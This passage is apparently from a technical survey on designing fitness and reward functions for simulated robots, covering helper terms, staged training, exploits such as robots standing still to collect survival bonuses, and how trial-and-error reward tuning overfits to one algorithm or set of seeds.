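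The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that hop on one leg, walk on two and walk on four. After 300 generations, reinforcement learning was consistently faster with the evolved potentials than with the hand-designed reward alone. The evolved potentials also matched or beat a potential taken from a fully trained controller's estimates of future reward. Sapora and colleagues suggest that those estimates are accurate only in the states a skilled controller visits, while a controller early in training needs guidance in other states.

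In another set of tests, a program estimated the task reward from 100 recordings of a skilled controller. With this reward, the evolved potentials improved learning in all of the robots, while the trained controller's estimates slowed it in some. The advantage persisted when the researchers replaced 5% of the robot's actions with random ones, and when they changed the lengths of its limbs.

Evolving one potential takes 19,200 training runs, with 64 copies in each of 300 generations, and the search was still improving when it stopped. Sapora and colleagues recommend the method only where a fast simulator can handle that many runs and the final training happens somewhere more expensive, such as on a real robot.

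### Staged scores and harder environments

A designer who wants to evolve the controller directly can give up the guarantee in the early generations and restore the task measure later. The survey by Nelson and colleagues describes two incremental classes, functional and environmental, that offer ways to do this.

Lewis, Fagg and Solidum (1992), in *Genetic Programming Approach to the Construction of a Neural Network*, used a staged fitness function for a six-legged robot. Distance walked gives little guidance at first, because a random network rarely moves six legs in a useful rhythm. The researchers therefore first evolved a small circuit that swung a single leg back and forth, and scored it on how well it oscillated. They then evolved the connections between these circuits so that the legs worked together and the robot walked.

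The first stage built part of the solution into the search, since the designers had decided that walking should come from coupled oscillators. The designer must also decide when to switch scores. A poor intermediate score or a badly timed switch can produce worse results than using the final score throughout. The last stage restores the intended objective, but the population starts it with behaviors from the earlier stage, as in the swarm experiment where robots that had first learned to walk still mostly failed to gather.

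Starting with an easy environment and making it harder over the generations avoids the need for a second score. In the lamp example, a first generation of 100 robots had about a 1% chance of including one that reached the lamp. If the designer starts the robots close enough that one in 50 arrives by luck, the chance rises to 87%. Later generations can start further away, and the score remains one point for arriving and none otherwise.

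Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, tested this approach with a simulated predator that had to catch its prey. In the full task, the prey got a head start and left the predator's sensor range, so the predator had to remember where it had gone. The researchers began with easier versions and gradually gave the prey a longer head start and more speed. Once the predators had mastered one version, evolution searched for modifications to the best controller so far, which restored variety to a population whose members had become nearly identical.

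Gomez and Miikkulainen compared incremental evolution with direct evolution on the full task. The incremental approach produced more effective predators with more general behavior. They explain that starting directly on a hard task often produces mechanical routines, such as moving back and forth, that gain a little fitness without solving the problem.

Gradually making the environment harder works only if the task has a suitable parameter to adjust, such as distance or speed, and if the skills learned on the easy version carry over. For example, a robot that learns to reach a nearby lamp by driving straight at it has learned the wrong behavior for an arena with walls. The designer can justify the choice of parameter in advance, but usually finds the size of each increase by trial and error.

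### Helper terms that fade out

Another option is to keep the unsafe helper term and gradually reduce its weight:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} + \beta\,H ,$$

where $H$ is the helper term's total and $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 during the search. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a method of this kind for reinforcement learning, PIES. It preserves the optimal controllers because the helper term is absent by the end. They point out the price, which is that the learner spends part of its training without the help.

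Take controllers A and B again, with $H$ as the progress made towards the goal. A averages 5 metres and B always makes 9, so their scores are $2.5 + 5\beta$ and $9\beta$. B scores higher until $\beta$ drops below 0.625. If $\beta$ falls steadily to zero over 50 generations, A overtakes B in generation 19. A has to survive in the population until then, or evolution has to find it again.

Fading the helper term doesn't change the order of the robots in a population that has never succeeded, so selection by rank continues as before. If no robot has arrived by the time $\beta$ reaches zero, all of them score zero and the bootstrap problem returns. A designer could instead wait for the first successes before reducing $\beta$.

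Bahrpeyma sorts such methods by what their designers have proved. The strongest class preserves the optimal controllers exactly. It includes fixed potentials, and also potentials that change during training if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the robot left and adds the new state's potential as it was when the robot arrived. Fading belongs to a weaker class, where the solution agrees with the original task only in the limit. Many adaptive methods have no proof of either kind, including some that sensibly adjust a helper term according to measured performance on the task.

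Even a published proof may not hold. In 2015, Harutyunyan and others presented a method for converting any advice about actions into a changing potential, apparently with the full guarantee. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and others showed in 2022 that the guarantee covered only the first action of an episode, and proposed PIES as a replacement. Bahrpeyma has reclassified the 2015 method as having only empirical support.

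Forbes and colleagues offer an alternative to fading out exploration bonuses, such as rewards for novelty. Their method adds the bonus when the agent earns it, then subtracts the same amount, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. In two small simulated worlds, this stopped reinforcement learners from settling on worse behaviour for the sake of the bonus, and in some cases it sped up learning. However, it doesn't help evolution that selects on episode totals, because a bonus subtracted in full leaves tied controllers still tied.

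The theorems establish much less about whether a helper term saves time. Bahrpeyma finds only partial results. One analysis links learning time to the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward, a number that a good helper term reduces. Another proves that particular terms reduce the number of trials needed by one kind of exploring learner. No general result establishes how quickly a term can change before it destabilises the learner. The theory also doesn't fully predict how learners that use deep neural networks behave. Adding a constant to the potential should not change which controller is best, yet Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well the shaping worked.

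## Adjusting the function by repeated trials

The theorems on helper terms do not supply weights, and they cannot tell a designer whether a search will find the controllers that score best. Designers usually settle both questions by running the search, looking at the robots it produces and revising the function. One round of this work has six steps:

1. Run the search several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the first controllers and the mutations.
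2. Test the best controller from each run on the task measure as well as the score.
3. Watch those controllers at work.
4. Describe the fault as a behaviour, such as "stands still", and find the term or the feature of the simulator that makes it profitable.
5. Change one thing, which can be a term, the environment or the search algorithm.
6. Run the same number of seeds again and compare the results on the task measure.

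A designer who runs only a few seeds can miss faults that appear in only some runs. A fault that affects one run in five has a 49% chance of turning up among three runs and 89% among ten. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained six simulated robots with a simple relative of evolution strategies, using 100 seeds for each. About 70% of the seeds gave a good controller on five of the robots, but only 20% did on a two-legged walker. A designer who tried three seeds on the walker, as many studies did, would have had about an even chance of seeing only failures, and might have rewritten a reward that worked.

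The last step uses the task measure because each revision changes the scale of the score. Raising a bonus from 1 to 2 points per step adds 1,000 points to the score of a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps, even if it moves as before. Changing one thing at a time makes it clear what caused an improvement, unlike in the repair of the walking swarm. Revising the function many times on the same trials can overfit it to them.

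Comparing the score with the task measure helps to narrow down the repair:

| Score | Task measure | Likely fault | First repair to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A term rewards something other than the task | Remove or shrink that term |
| Low | Low | The search cannot start, or gets stuck early | Add a helper term, ease the environment or change the algorithm |
| High | High, but by impossible or unwanted means | The simulator has a bug, or the task measure lacks a criterion | Fix the simulator or add the criterion |

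To judge whether a score is high, a designer can work out what a trivial robot would earn, such as one that never moves.

### Walking robots that stood still

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, went through several such rounds with five robots in the free physics simulator PyBullet. The hopper has one leg, the walker and the half-cheetah have two, the ant has four, and the humanoid has 17 motorised joints. Each robot had up to 1,000 time steps per episode to travel towards a distant target. A fall ended the episode for every robot except the half-cheetah. The researchers evolved controllers with OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy that OpenAI introduced in 2017, and compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

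They began with PyBullet's own reward, which its developers had designed for reinforcement learning. It is the sum of six terms:

| Term | What it measures at each step | Weight for the humanoid | Weight for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Speed towards the target | 1 | 1 |
| Upright bonus | A constant, as long as the robot has not fallen | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity cost | Motor command times joint speed, averaged over the joints | −8.5 | −2.0 |
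| Stall cost | Squared motor command, averaged over the joints | −0.425 | −0.1 |
| Joint-limit cost | Number of joints at the end of their range | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Falling cost | Whether the robot has fallen | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Over ten runs per robot, OpenAI-ES earned more reward than PPO on every robot except the humanoid. But when Pagliuca and colleagues plotted how far each robot travelled towards the target, the robots trained with PPO got much farther. In most runs, the evolved robots found a posture they could hold and stayed in it. The evolved humanoids moved on the spot to delay falling as long as possible.

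This earned a net reward because of the upright bonus. A robot that stands for a full episode collects 1,000 points at 1.0 per step. It incurs no electricity penalty because its joints do not move. Holding the posture with every motor at half strength incurs a stall penalty of 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025 points per step, which is 25 points per episode.

The table compares three imaginary hoppers under different bonuses and leaves out the costs. One stands still, one lunges forwards at a speed of 2 and falls after 100 steps, and one hops steadily at a speed of 1.

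| Hopper | Progress | Total with a bonus of 1 | Total with a bonus of 0.01 | Total without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Lunges and falls | 200 | 300 | 201 | 200 |
| Hops steadily | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,010 | 1,000 |

Steady hopping scores highest in every column, so the bonus does not change which of the three behaviours is best. But with a bonus of 1, a lunge scores less than a third as much as standing still. Because a lunge is a first step towards hopping, selection discards the robots that have begun to move, and the score is deceptive in the same way as closeness to a lamp behind a wall. A designer could calculate these scores before the first run. After a run, the problem shows up as a score that levels off near the bonus multiplied by the number of steps while the distance stays close to zero.

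### Rebuilding the function one fault at a time

Pagliuca and colleagues then stripped the function down to the progress term and added others only when a robot needed them.

**Hopper and walker.** Progress alone was enough. These robots cannot bend sideways, which removes one way of falling.

**Half-cheetah.** Progress alone worked in some runs, but in others the robot did not use all its joints properly, a fault that looking only at the best run would have missed. The researchers restored the penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit, and the robot then moved well in all ten runs.

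**Ant.** With progress and the joint-limit penalty, some runs produced good walkers, but in others the ant slid forwards and fell, or did not move. The researchers added an upright bonus of 0.01 and a stall cost of 0.01, and the ant then did rather well in every run. Over a full episode the upright bonus is worth 10 points instead of 1,000, so it can separate two robots that make equal progress but can hardly outweigh progress.

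The evolved humanoids exploited the way PyBullet handles joint limits. When a motor pushes a joint past its limit, the simulator applies a torque that pushes it back. The humanoids drove their joints past the limits for several steps and then reversed the motors, so the two torques added up and launched the robot towards the target. It moved fast for a moment and then fell. The researchers added a penalty for pushing joints past their limits. They also raised the upright bonus to 0.75 to make falls less likely, and subtracted 0.1 for each radian the robot was turned away from the target, to help it learn to turn. The finished function worked rather well in most runs.

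The repaired functions were as follows:

| Term | Hopper and walker | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint-limit cost | none | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Upright bonus | none | none | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Stall cost | none | none | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Pushing past a joint limit | none | none | none | penalised |
| Heading error, in radians | none | none | none | −0.1 |

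Some of these repairs are better justified than others. The reason for removing the large bonus applies to any robot that can stand still. The joint-limit penalties also have a justification beyond the results, because a real robot would get no free push from its joint stops. The humanoid's bonus of 0.75 is ad hoc. By the arithmetic above, a humanoid that stood still for a whole episode would earn 750 points from it, so a designer might have expected the original fault to return. Perhaps it did not return because standing is hard with 17 joints, or because the new function dropped the heavy penalty for electricity used in movement. The published results cannot settle this because they cover the finished humanoid function, not each of its last three changes separately.

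The joint-limit exploit could also have been removed at its source by correcting how the simulator handles joint limits, instead of adding a new term. A penalty reduces the reward for the exploit but leaves the false physics in place, and a later controller may find another way to use it. Correcting the simulator is better if the controller has to run on a real robot, though it takes more work and may alter every earlier result.

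### Why the repaired rewards failed with PPO

Pagliuca and colleagues also trained PPO with the repaired functions. PPO performed much worse with these than with the original functions on every robot except the humanoid. The hopper and the walker never improved. The half-cheetah and the ant improved at first, but then learning became unstable and the distance they travelled fell.

The researchers attribute this to where the two algorithms add randomness. OpenAI-ES varies the network's weights and adds only slight noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to the motor commands. Its controllers are therefore nearly deterministic, and the same sensor readings produce almost the same commands. PPO trains a stochastic controller, which tries random variations of its commands at every step.

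A robot with such unsteady commands cannot easily settle into a fixed posture, so it is less likely to get stuck standing still. It also has to learn to balance before it can walk, and the upright bonus rewards that first stage. A robot with steady commands can learn to walk without mastering balance first, so the bonus mainly raises its reward for standing still. The humanoid result is consistent with this account, since the humanoid's repaired function was the only one that kept a large bonus.

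Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Control*, followed this up by switching the upright bonus on and off for four algorithms. The other two were TD3 and SAC, reinforcement learning methods that reuse stored experience. They ran each combination ten times and measured the distance travelled. With PyBullet's hopper and walker, they found:

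| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walked | Stood still |
| PPO | Fell after a few steps | Improved |
| TD3 | Failed with the walker and in some runs with the hopper | Improved |
| SAC | Walked in most runs | Similar on average, with smaller differences between runs |

They repeated the test with a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. All four algorithms learned to walk there without the bonus, and all travelled less far with it. The bonus therefore tends to help a search that fails without it and harm one that would have succeeded anyway, which gives the designer a reason to try without a bonus first.

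TD3 does not fit the original explanation neatly, because it trains a deterministic controller and still benefited from the bonus. Milano and Nolfi suggest that algorithms also differ in how well they explore, whatever kind of controller they train. When they gave OpenAI-ES the large, adjustable noise that PPO uses, it performed worse on the hopper, the walker and the humanoid, which confirms that heavy noise makes the task harder for evolution. A more direct test would be to check whether the upright bonus begins to help evolved robots once their commands are that noisy.

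*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports training the PyBullet walker using TD3 with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and testing every controller without a bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus the robot fell forwards and did not discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. The evolved walkers of Pagliuca and colleagues stood still with a bonus of 1, so whether a value is too large depends on the algorithm.

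### Survival bonuses as a trap in benchmarks

Mania and colleagues found the same fault a year before the PyBullet study, in MuJoCo, another physics simulator. MuJoCo's standard humanoid task gives 5 points for each step without a fall. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore scores about 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for using its motors, and it can score slightly more than 5,000 by falling forwards at the very end.

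A humanoid can earn a high reward by standing still, which undermined some published comparisons. Researchers often measured how many episodes an algorithm needed to reach a fixed reward, and two earlier studies had set that threshold at 2,500 and 5,280. A motionless humanoid easily passes the first and comes close to the second. Mania and colleagues instead used 6,000, which a humanoid cannot reach by standing still.

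Their search method adjusts a matrix of weights that maps sensor readings directly to motor commands, with no randomness in the commands. With the standard reward, it found robots that stood still for all 1,000 steps. The researchers suspected that the bonus for standing was meant to help stochastic controllers, which cannot keep still, so they subtracted it during training. They restored it for the final evaluation, which kept the reported scores comparable with those of other studies. Their best humanoids averaged over 11,500 points.

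Even without the bonus, some humanoids among the 100 seeds hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, mostly in the runs that learned slowly. Whether these gaits are faults depends on the task. If the designer wants only distance, they are inefficient, and a longer search or more seeds may be enough to find better ones. If the robot has to face forwards, the task measure lacks a criterion and the function needs another term.

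Changing the environment can also stop robots from standing still. In *Learning to Locomote*, the network outputs target joint angles, which a simpler controller converts into motor torques. A robot can then stand by outputting the same angles at every step, so training settles on standing more often than when the network sets the torques itself. *Learning to Locomote* addresses this by starting episodes from a wide range of positions, which makes one set of angles less likely to keep the robot upright. Once the robot has learned a basic gait, episodes return to the usual, nearly fixed starting position.

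### Exploits found by watching

A designer can detect that a robot is standing still by measuring the distance it travels. Other faults are harder to find because even the measure the designer trusts looks good. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases, several involving simulated creatures whose bodies evolved together with their controllers.

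In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. They did reach the speeds he measured, so he could not have found the fault by comparing numbers. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation before measuring its speed, which used up the energy stored in its height. Penalizing tall bodies would have been a worse fix, because it would also have ruled out tall creatures that walked.

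Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and had to revise his score again after his first repair failed. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never left the ground. He then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures were very tall and seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked off with its foot and toppled head first, which swung its foot high into the air.

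The first warning was an implausibly large improvement. The simulator had worked correctly, so a new environment or algorithm would not have fixed the problem. The score measured the height of only one part of the body, on the assumption that the rest would rise with it. Measuring the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment would probably have stopped creatures from scoring well by toppling, because a toppling creature always has some part near the ground.

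Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe nearly the same mistake with a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to turn the block upside down. They recommend also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the red block line up with the blue one.

Other exploits come from the simulator. In experiments on soft robots by Nick Cheney and others, the program used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the resulting vibration carried the robots quickly along. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body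 size and changed how the program chose its time steps. They had to fix the environment because no reasonable score for walking could have distinguished speed gained from this vibration from speed gained by legitimate movement.

Near-perfect scores in the first few generations are another sign of this kind of fault. Robert Feldt saw them in 1997 when he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

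Switching to another algorithm is a poor fix for any of these exploits. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. If an exploit disappears after a switch, the new algorithm may not have found it yet. The standing robots were a different case, because walking already earned more than standing under PyBullet's reward and the evolution strategy had failed to learn it.

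A richer environment can sometimes take the place of extra reward terms. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) kept the reward deliberately simple and trained robots with reinforcement learning on many kinds of terrain. The robots learned to jump, crouch and turn, skills that would be hard to write a sensible reward for. On flat ground, a designer who wanted a robot to jump would have had to reward jumping directly, with the risks that Krcah ran into.

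### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Both sides of the PyBullet result still appear in recent work. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoids by reinforcement learning, gives a constant reward for each step the robot survives, with the stated aims of discouraging early falls and keeping the total reward positive. Keeping the total positive matters when a function has many penalties, because a robot that loses reward at every step can score higher by falling and ending the episode early.

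Evolutionary studies have kept using the smaller functions. Pagliuca (2026), in *Enhancing Performance of Evolutionary Strategies with Symmetric Sampling (Furthermore, Weight Decay)*, scored the hopper on progress alone and the half-cheetah on progress minus 0.1 for each joint at its limit, as in the earlier repairs. Pagliuca gives the penalty a somewhat different purpose, to discourage unnatural movements that get around PyBullet's physical limits.

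Pagliuca then held these functions constant and changed the algorithm. Symmetric sampling tests each random change to the weights twice, once added and once subtracted. The table shows the half-cheetah's average score over ten seeds for three evolution strategies.

| Evolution strategy | Original version | With symmetric sampling |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 325 | 1,192 |
| sNES | 296 | 1,328 |
| xNES | 351 | 1,561 |

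All three improvements were statistically significant. A designer who had seen only the original versions might have concluded that the half-cheetah needed more helper terms, even though the same function could produce scores about four times as high. With the hopper, symmetric sampling alone made no significant difference. The program probably measured progress as a speed, although the printed formula adds up the robot's displacement. The best hopper score averaged 1,863 and the target was only about a kilometre away, so the scores are not distances in metres.

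Two reinforcement learning algorithms can also need different rewards. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, trained a simulated G1 humanoid with a faster version of TD3, using a reward that others had tuned for PPO. PPO had produced a natural walk, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties made FastTD3's gait smooth. With the same penalties, PPO learned slowly and walked too slowly to be useful.

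The evidence is a visual comparison on one robot, but as in the PyBullet test, each reward suited the algorithm it was tuned for. Seo and colleagues also warn that the total reward may not show whether a controller is useful in practice. Penalties can also be too strong. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), where an AI agent ran the trial loop for a four-legged robot, aggressive penalties made the robot collapse at once and moderate ones gave the best results.

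Researchers still compare algorithms under a single reward. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots imitate recorded movements, trained a humanoid on 13 recordings with five seeds each. PPO earned an average of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080, which is partly why PPO became the benchmark's default. PPO did worst in *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), which used a different objective. Runners trained with TD3 or SAC covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while those trained with PPO took shorter strides and covered about 60 metres.

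The two studies differ in task, robot and software as well as in reward, so they cannot show how much of the reversal is due to the reward. The sprinting comparison reports a distance, which would mean the same thing if someone retuned the reward for PPO, whereas a new reward would change the scale of the imitation scores. A designer who borrows a reward function from either study would have to repeat the trials before using it with another algorithm.

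## Checking whether repeated trials have overfitted the objective

A predictive model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. A designer can overfit a reward function in a similar way by trying several versions with one algorithm, one group of settings and a few seeds, then keeping the one that did best. That version may have had lucky seeds, or it may work well only with those settings.

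### Luck in the choice of a winner

Suppose a designer tests ten equally good versions of a fitness function, each of which produces controllers that succeed in 60% of trials in the long run. The designer runs five seeds per version. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the average of five has a standard error of $18/\sqrt{5}$, or about 8 points. Some of the ten averages will be above 60% and some below, and the designer keeps the version with the highest average.

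The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore look like

$$60 + 1.54 \times 8 \approx 72\%.$$

With new seeds, its expected success rate is 60% again. The illusion grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of seeds:

| Versions tried | Apparent success of the best, 5 seeds each | Apparent success of the best, 20 seeds each |
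|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 10 | 72% | 66% |
| 50 | 78% | 69% |

If the versions do differ, picking the best one helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose the true success rates of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 4 points around 60%. With five seeds each, the winner's measured success rate will be about 74%, while its true rate will average about 63%.

### The same rewards under other algorithms and settings

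More seeds reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot show whether a function suits only one algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this with reinforcement learners. They define overfitting by comparing two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let $M_D(r)$ be the average result on the task measure when learners train with $r$ under a range of conditions $D$, meaning algorithms, settings and environments. Then $r_1$ is overfitted to a narrower set of conditions $D_1$ if

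$$M_{D_1}(r_1) > M_{D_1}(r_2) \quad\text{but}\quad M_D(r_1) < M_D(r_2).$$

If $r_1$ gives 80% success with PPO and 30% with each of two other algorithms, while $r_2$ gives 70% with all three, a designer who tests only PPO will choose $r_1$.

Their test world was a shorter version of Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst world, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat and the task measure is the number of steps without hunger. Here an episode lasts 200 steps, food and water lie in two randomly chosen corners, and walls block some paths. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and thirst returns with a 10% chance per step. A reward function again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

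The researchers first trained agents by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect after each action in each state. They compared 5,196 reward functions, with ten agents per function, and changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the table. They then compared 107 functions written by human participants across Q-learning and three methods that train neural networks, PPO, A2C and DDQN. They always summed the task measure over the whole of training, so faster learning raised a function's score.

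They ranked the functions under each condition and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Conditions compared | Functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
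| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that if one function beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it has about a 53% chance of beating it at 0.8. Noise probably explains part of this low correlation, because with only ten agents per function, two rankings made under identical conditions would also differ. Booth and colleagues do not report by how much.

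Their retests of selected functions are stronger evidence. In 1,000 fresh runs at each discount factor, one function totalled about 12,600 steps without hunger over 2,000 episodes at 0.99, and about 94,300 at 0.8. Another had totalled 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over 5,000 episodes. The researchers chose it for this large gap, and in 30 fresh runs the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half, as expected after such a selection, but remained large.

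The retests also showed that one function had ranked first by luck. It had the best result in the first ten runs at a discount factor of 0.8, but in 1,000 new runs it averaged about 87,700, while a simpler function averaged about 107,300. The simpler function gave a reward of 0.5 on each step without hunger and −0.05 on each step with it, regardless of thirst, so it was only the task measure on a different scale. It also did well at the other two discount factors, though with the higher learning rate it scored about 53,800 and another function scored about 76,700. With both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the task measure itself.

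### Thirty experts

To see how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to train an agent in this world. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were PhD students. Each participant chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, watched plots of the results and submitted their best combination. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

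The world is small enough for a program to calculate the best possible controller under any reward function. The researchers calculated this controller for each submitted function and checked whether it scored as well on the task measure as the best possible controller for that measure. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted functions that ranked the wrong behaviour highest in at least some layouts.

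One participant's function shows how the layout matters. It gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and 1 when it was neither. Suppose an agent walks from the water to the food, eats ten times before it gets thirsty, and walks back. In the smaller grid, the corners with the food and water can be 3 steps apart or 9.

| Distance | Length of the trip | Reward for the trip | Reward for staying at the water |
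|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 16 steps | 11.35 | 8 |
| 9 steps | 28 steps | 14.05 | 14 |

The trip from the water to the food is clearly worthwhile at 3 steps but barely so at 9, where the agent gets thirsty and has to turn back before reaching the food in 61% of attempts. The best controller therefore stays beside the water and remains hungry. Food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible layouts, so a participant who trained only three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

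To look for overfitting, the researchers trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C with every reward function the participants had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if any discarded function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) met this definition. One of them discarded a function that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2.

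The 68% figure is probably somewhat too high. The threshold is only 4 steps per episode, and testing several discarded functions with three algorithms gave many chances to cross it by luck. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it cannot distinguish a function that suited that algorithm and those settings from one that was simply worse. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

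Participants tried 4.1 functions on average. They drew on folklore, intuition, hypotheses, reasoning, trial and error, and sometimes random choice, often switching between them. Half named a specific fault at least once before changing the function. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task measure alone.

Most participants (83%) set the four numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The best controller under the resulting function drinks for ever. Only 30% considered how rewards add up over an episode, although the learner maximises that total. Booth and colleagues identify this oversight as the main cause of the invalid functions.

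### Training well and stating the task

A reward function is valid if the controller with the highest possible total reward is also the best at the task. It works well for training if a particular search finds good controllers with it in the time available. For example, if the task is to reach a distant lamp, a reward of one point for reaching it is valid, but it works badly for training if no robot reaches the lamp early in the search.

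An invalid function can produce good behaviour if the search is too weak or too short to find the highest-scoring controller. In the example with four positions in a row and a bonus for each step to the right, a learner may at first head straight for the goal and only later discover that stepping back and forth scores higher. A designer who stops training before then sees good behaviour and keeps the function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that designers typically train for longer after settling on a function, which is when such a fault would appear.

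Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that is a setting of the algorithm. In evolutionary robotics, these correspond to the task measure and the fitness function. A designer can then tune the fitness function without changing the measure used to judge the results. Knox and colleagues likewise accept trial and error for shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the task measure, and also when watching a robot teaches the designer something new about what the task requires.

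### Five checks

A designer can run the following checks before publishing a function, and a reviewer can ask for them.

| Check | What to do | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh seeds | Rerun the winner and a simple alternative with new seeds | A lucky winner |
| Second algorithm | Train with the same function and a different search method | A function that suits one algorithm |
| Held-out environments | Train new controllers in layouts that played no part in the tuning | A function that is valid only in some layouts |
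| Removal of terms | Drop each term in turn and retrain | Terms that do nothing |
| Ranking by hand | Put a few recorded behaviours in order and compare their totals | A function that misstates the task |

For the first check, the designer should fix the number of seeds in advance. If 20 seeds give each average a standard error of 4 points, the difference between two functions' averages has a standard error of 5.7, so a real gain of 12 points would be distinguishable from noise. Extra test episodes are no substitute for seeds. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) judged each reward function on 125 episodes from only five training runs. More episodes would measure those five runs more precisely but wouldn't show how another run would turn out.

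Testing with a second algorithm matters most when the function will be used to compare algorithms, because the algorithm used during tuning has an advantage, as it did with the PyBullet rewards. The comparison in *LocoMuJoCo* also used one settings file for all three algorithms, so the conditions were equal, but they could still have suited PPO best. The same bias can affect a test of one component of an algorithm. If a designer tuned the reward with the component switched on, performance may drop without it only because the reward no longer fits.

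Testing a fitness or reward function in held-out environments requires training new controllers there from scratch. Moving a trained controller to a new layout tests whether that controller transfers, not whether the function still specifies the task there.

Testing each term by removing it takes one set of runs per term, so a function with nine terms and ten seeds needs 90 extra runs. Two terms with the same effect can both look useless, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Starting with few terms and adding others only as needed takes fewer runs. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* and ended up with fewer than ten terms for walking, where such rewards often have more than 20. The same terms worked with three algorithms and two humanoid robots, which shows that they were sufficient but not that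 each was necessary.

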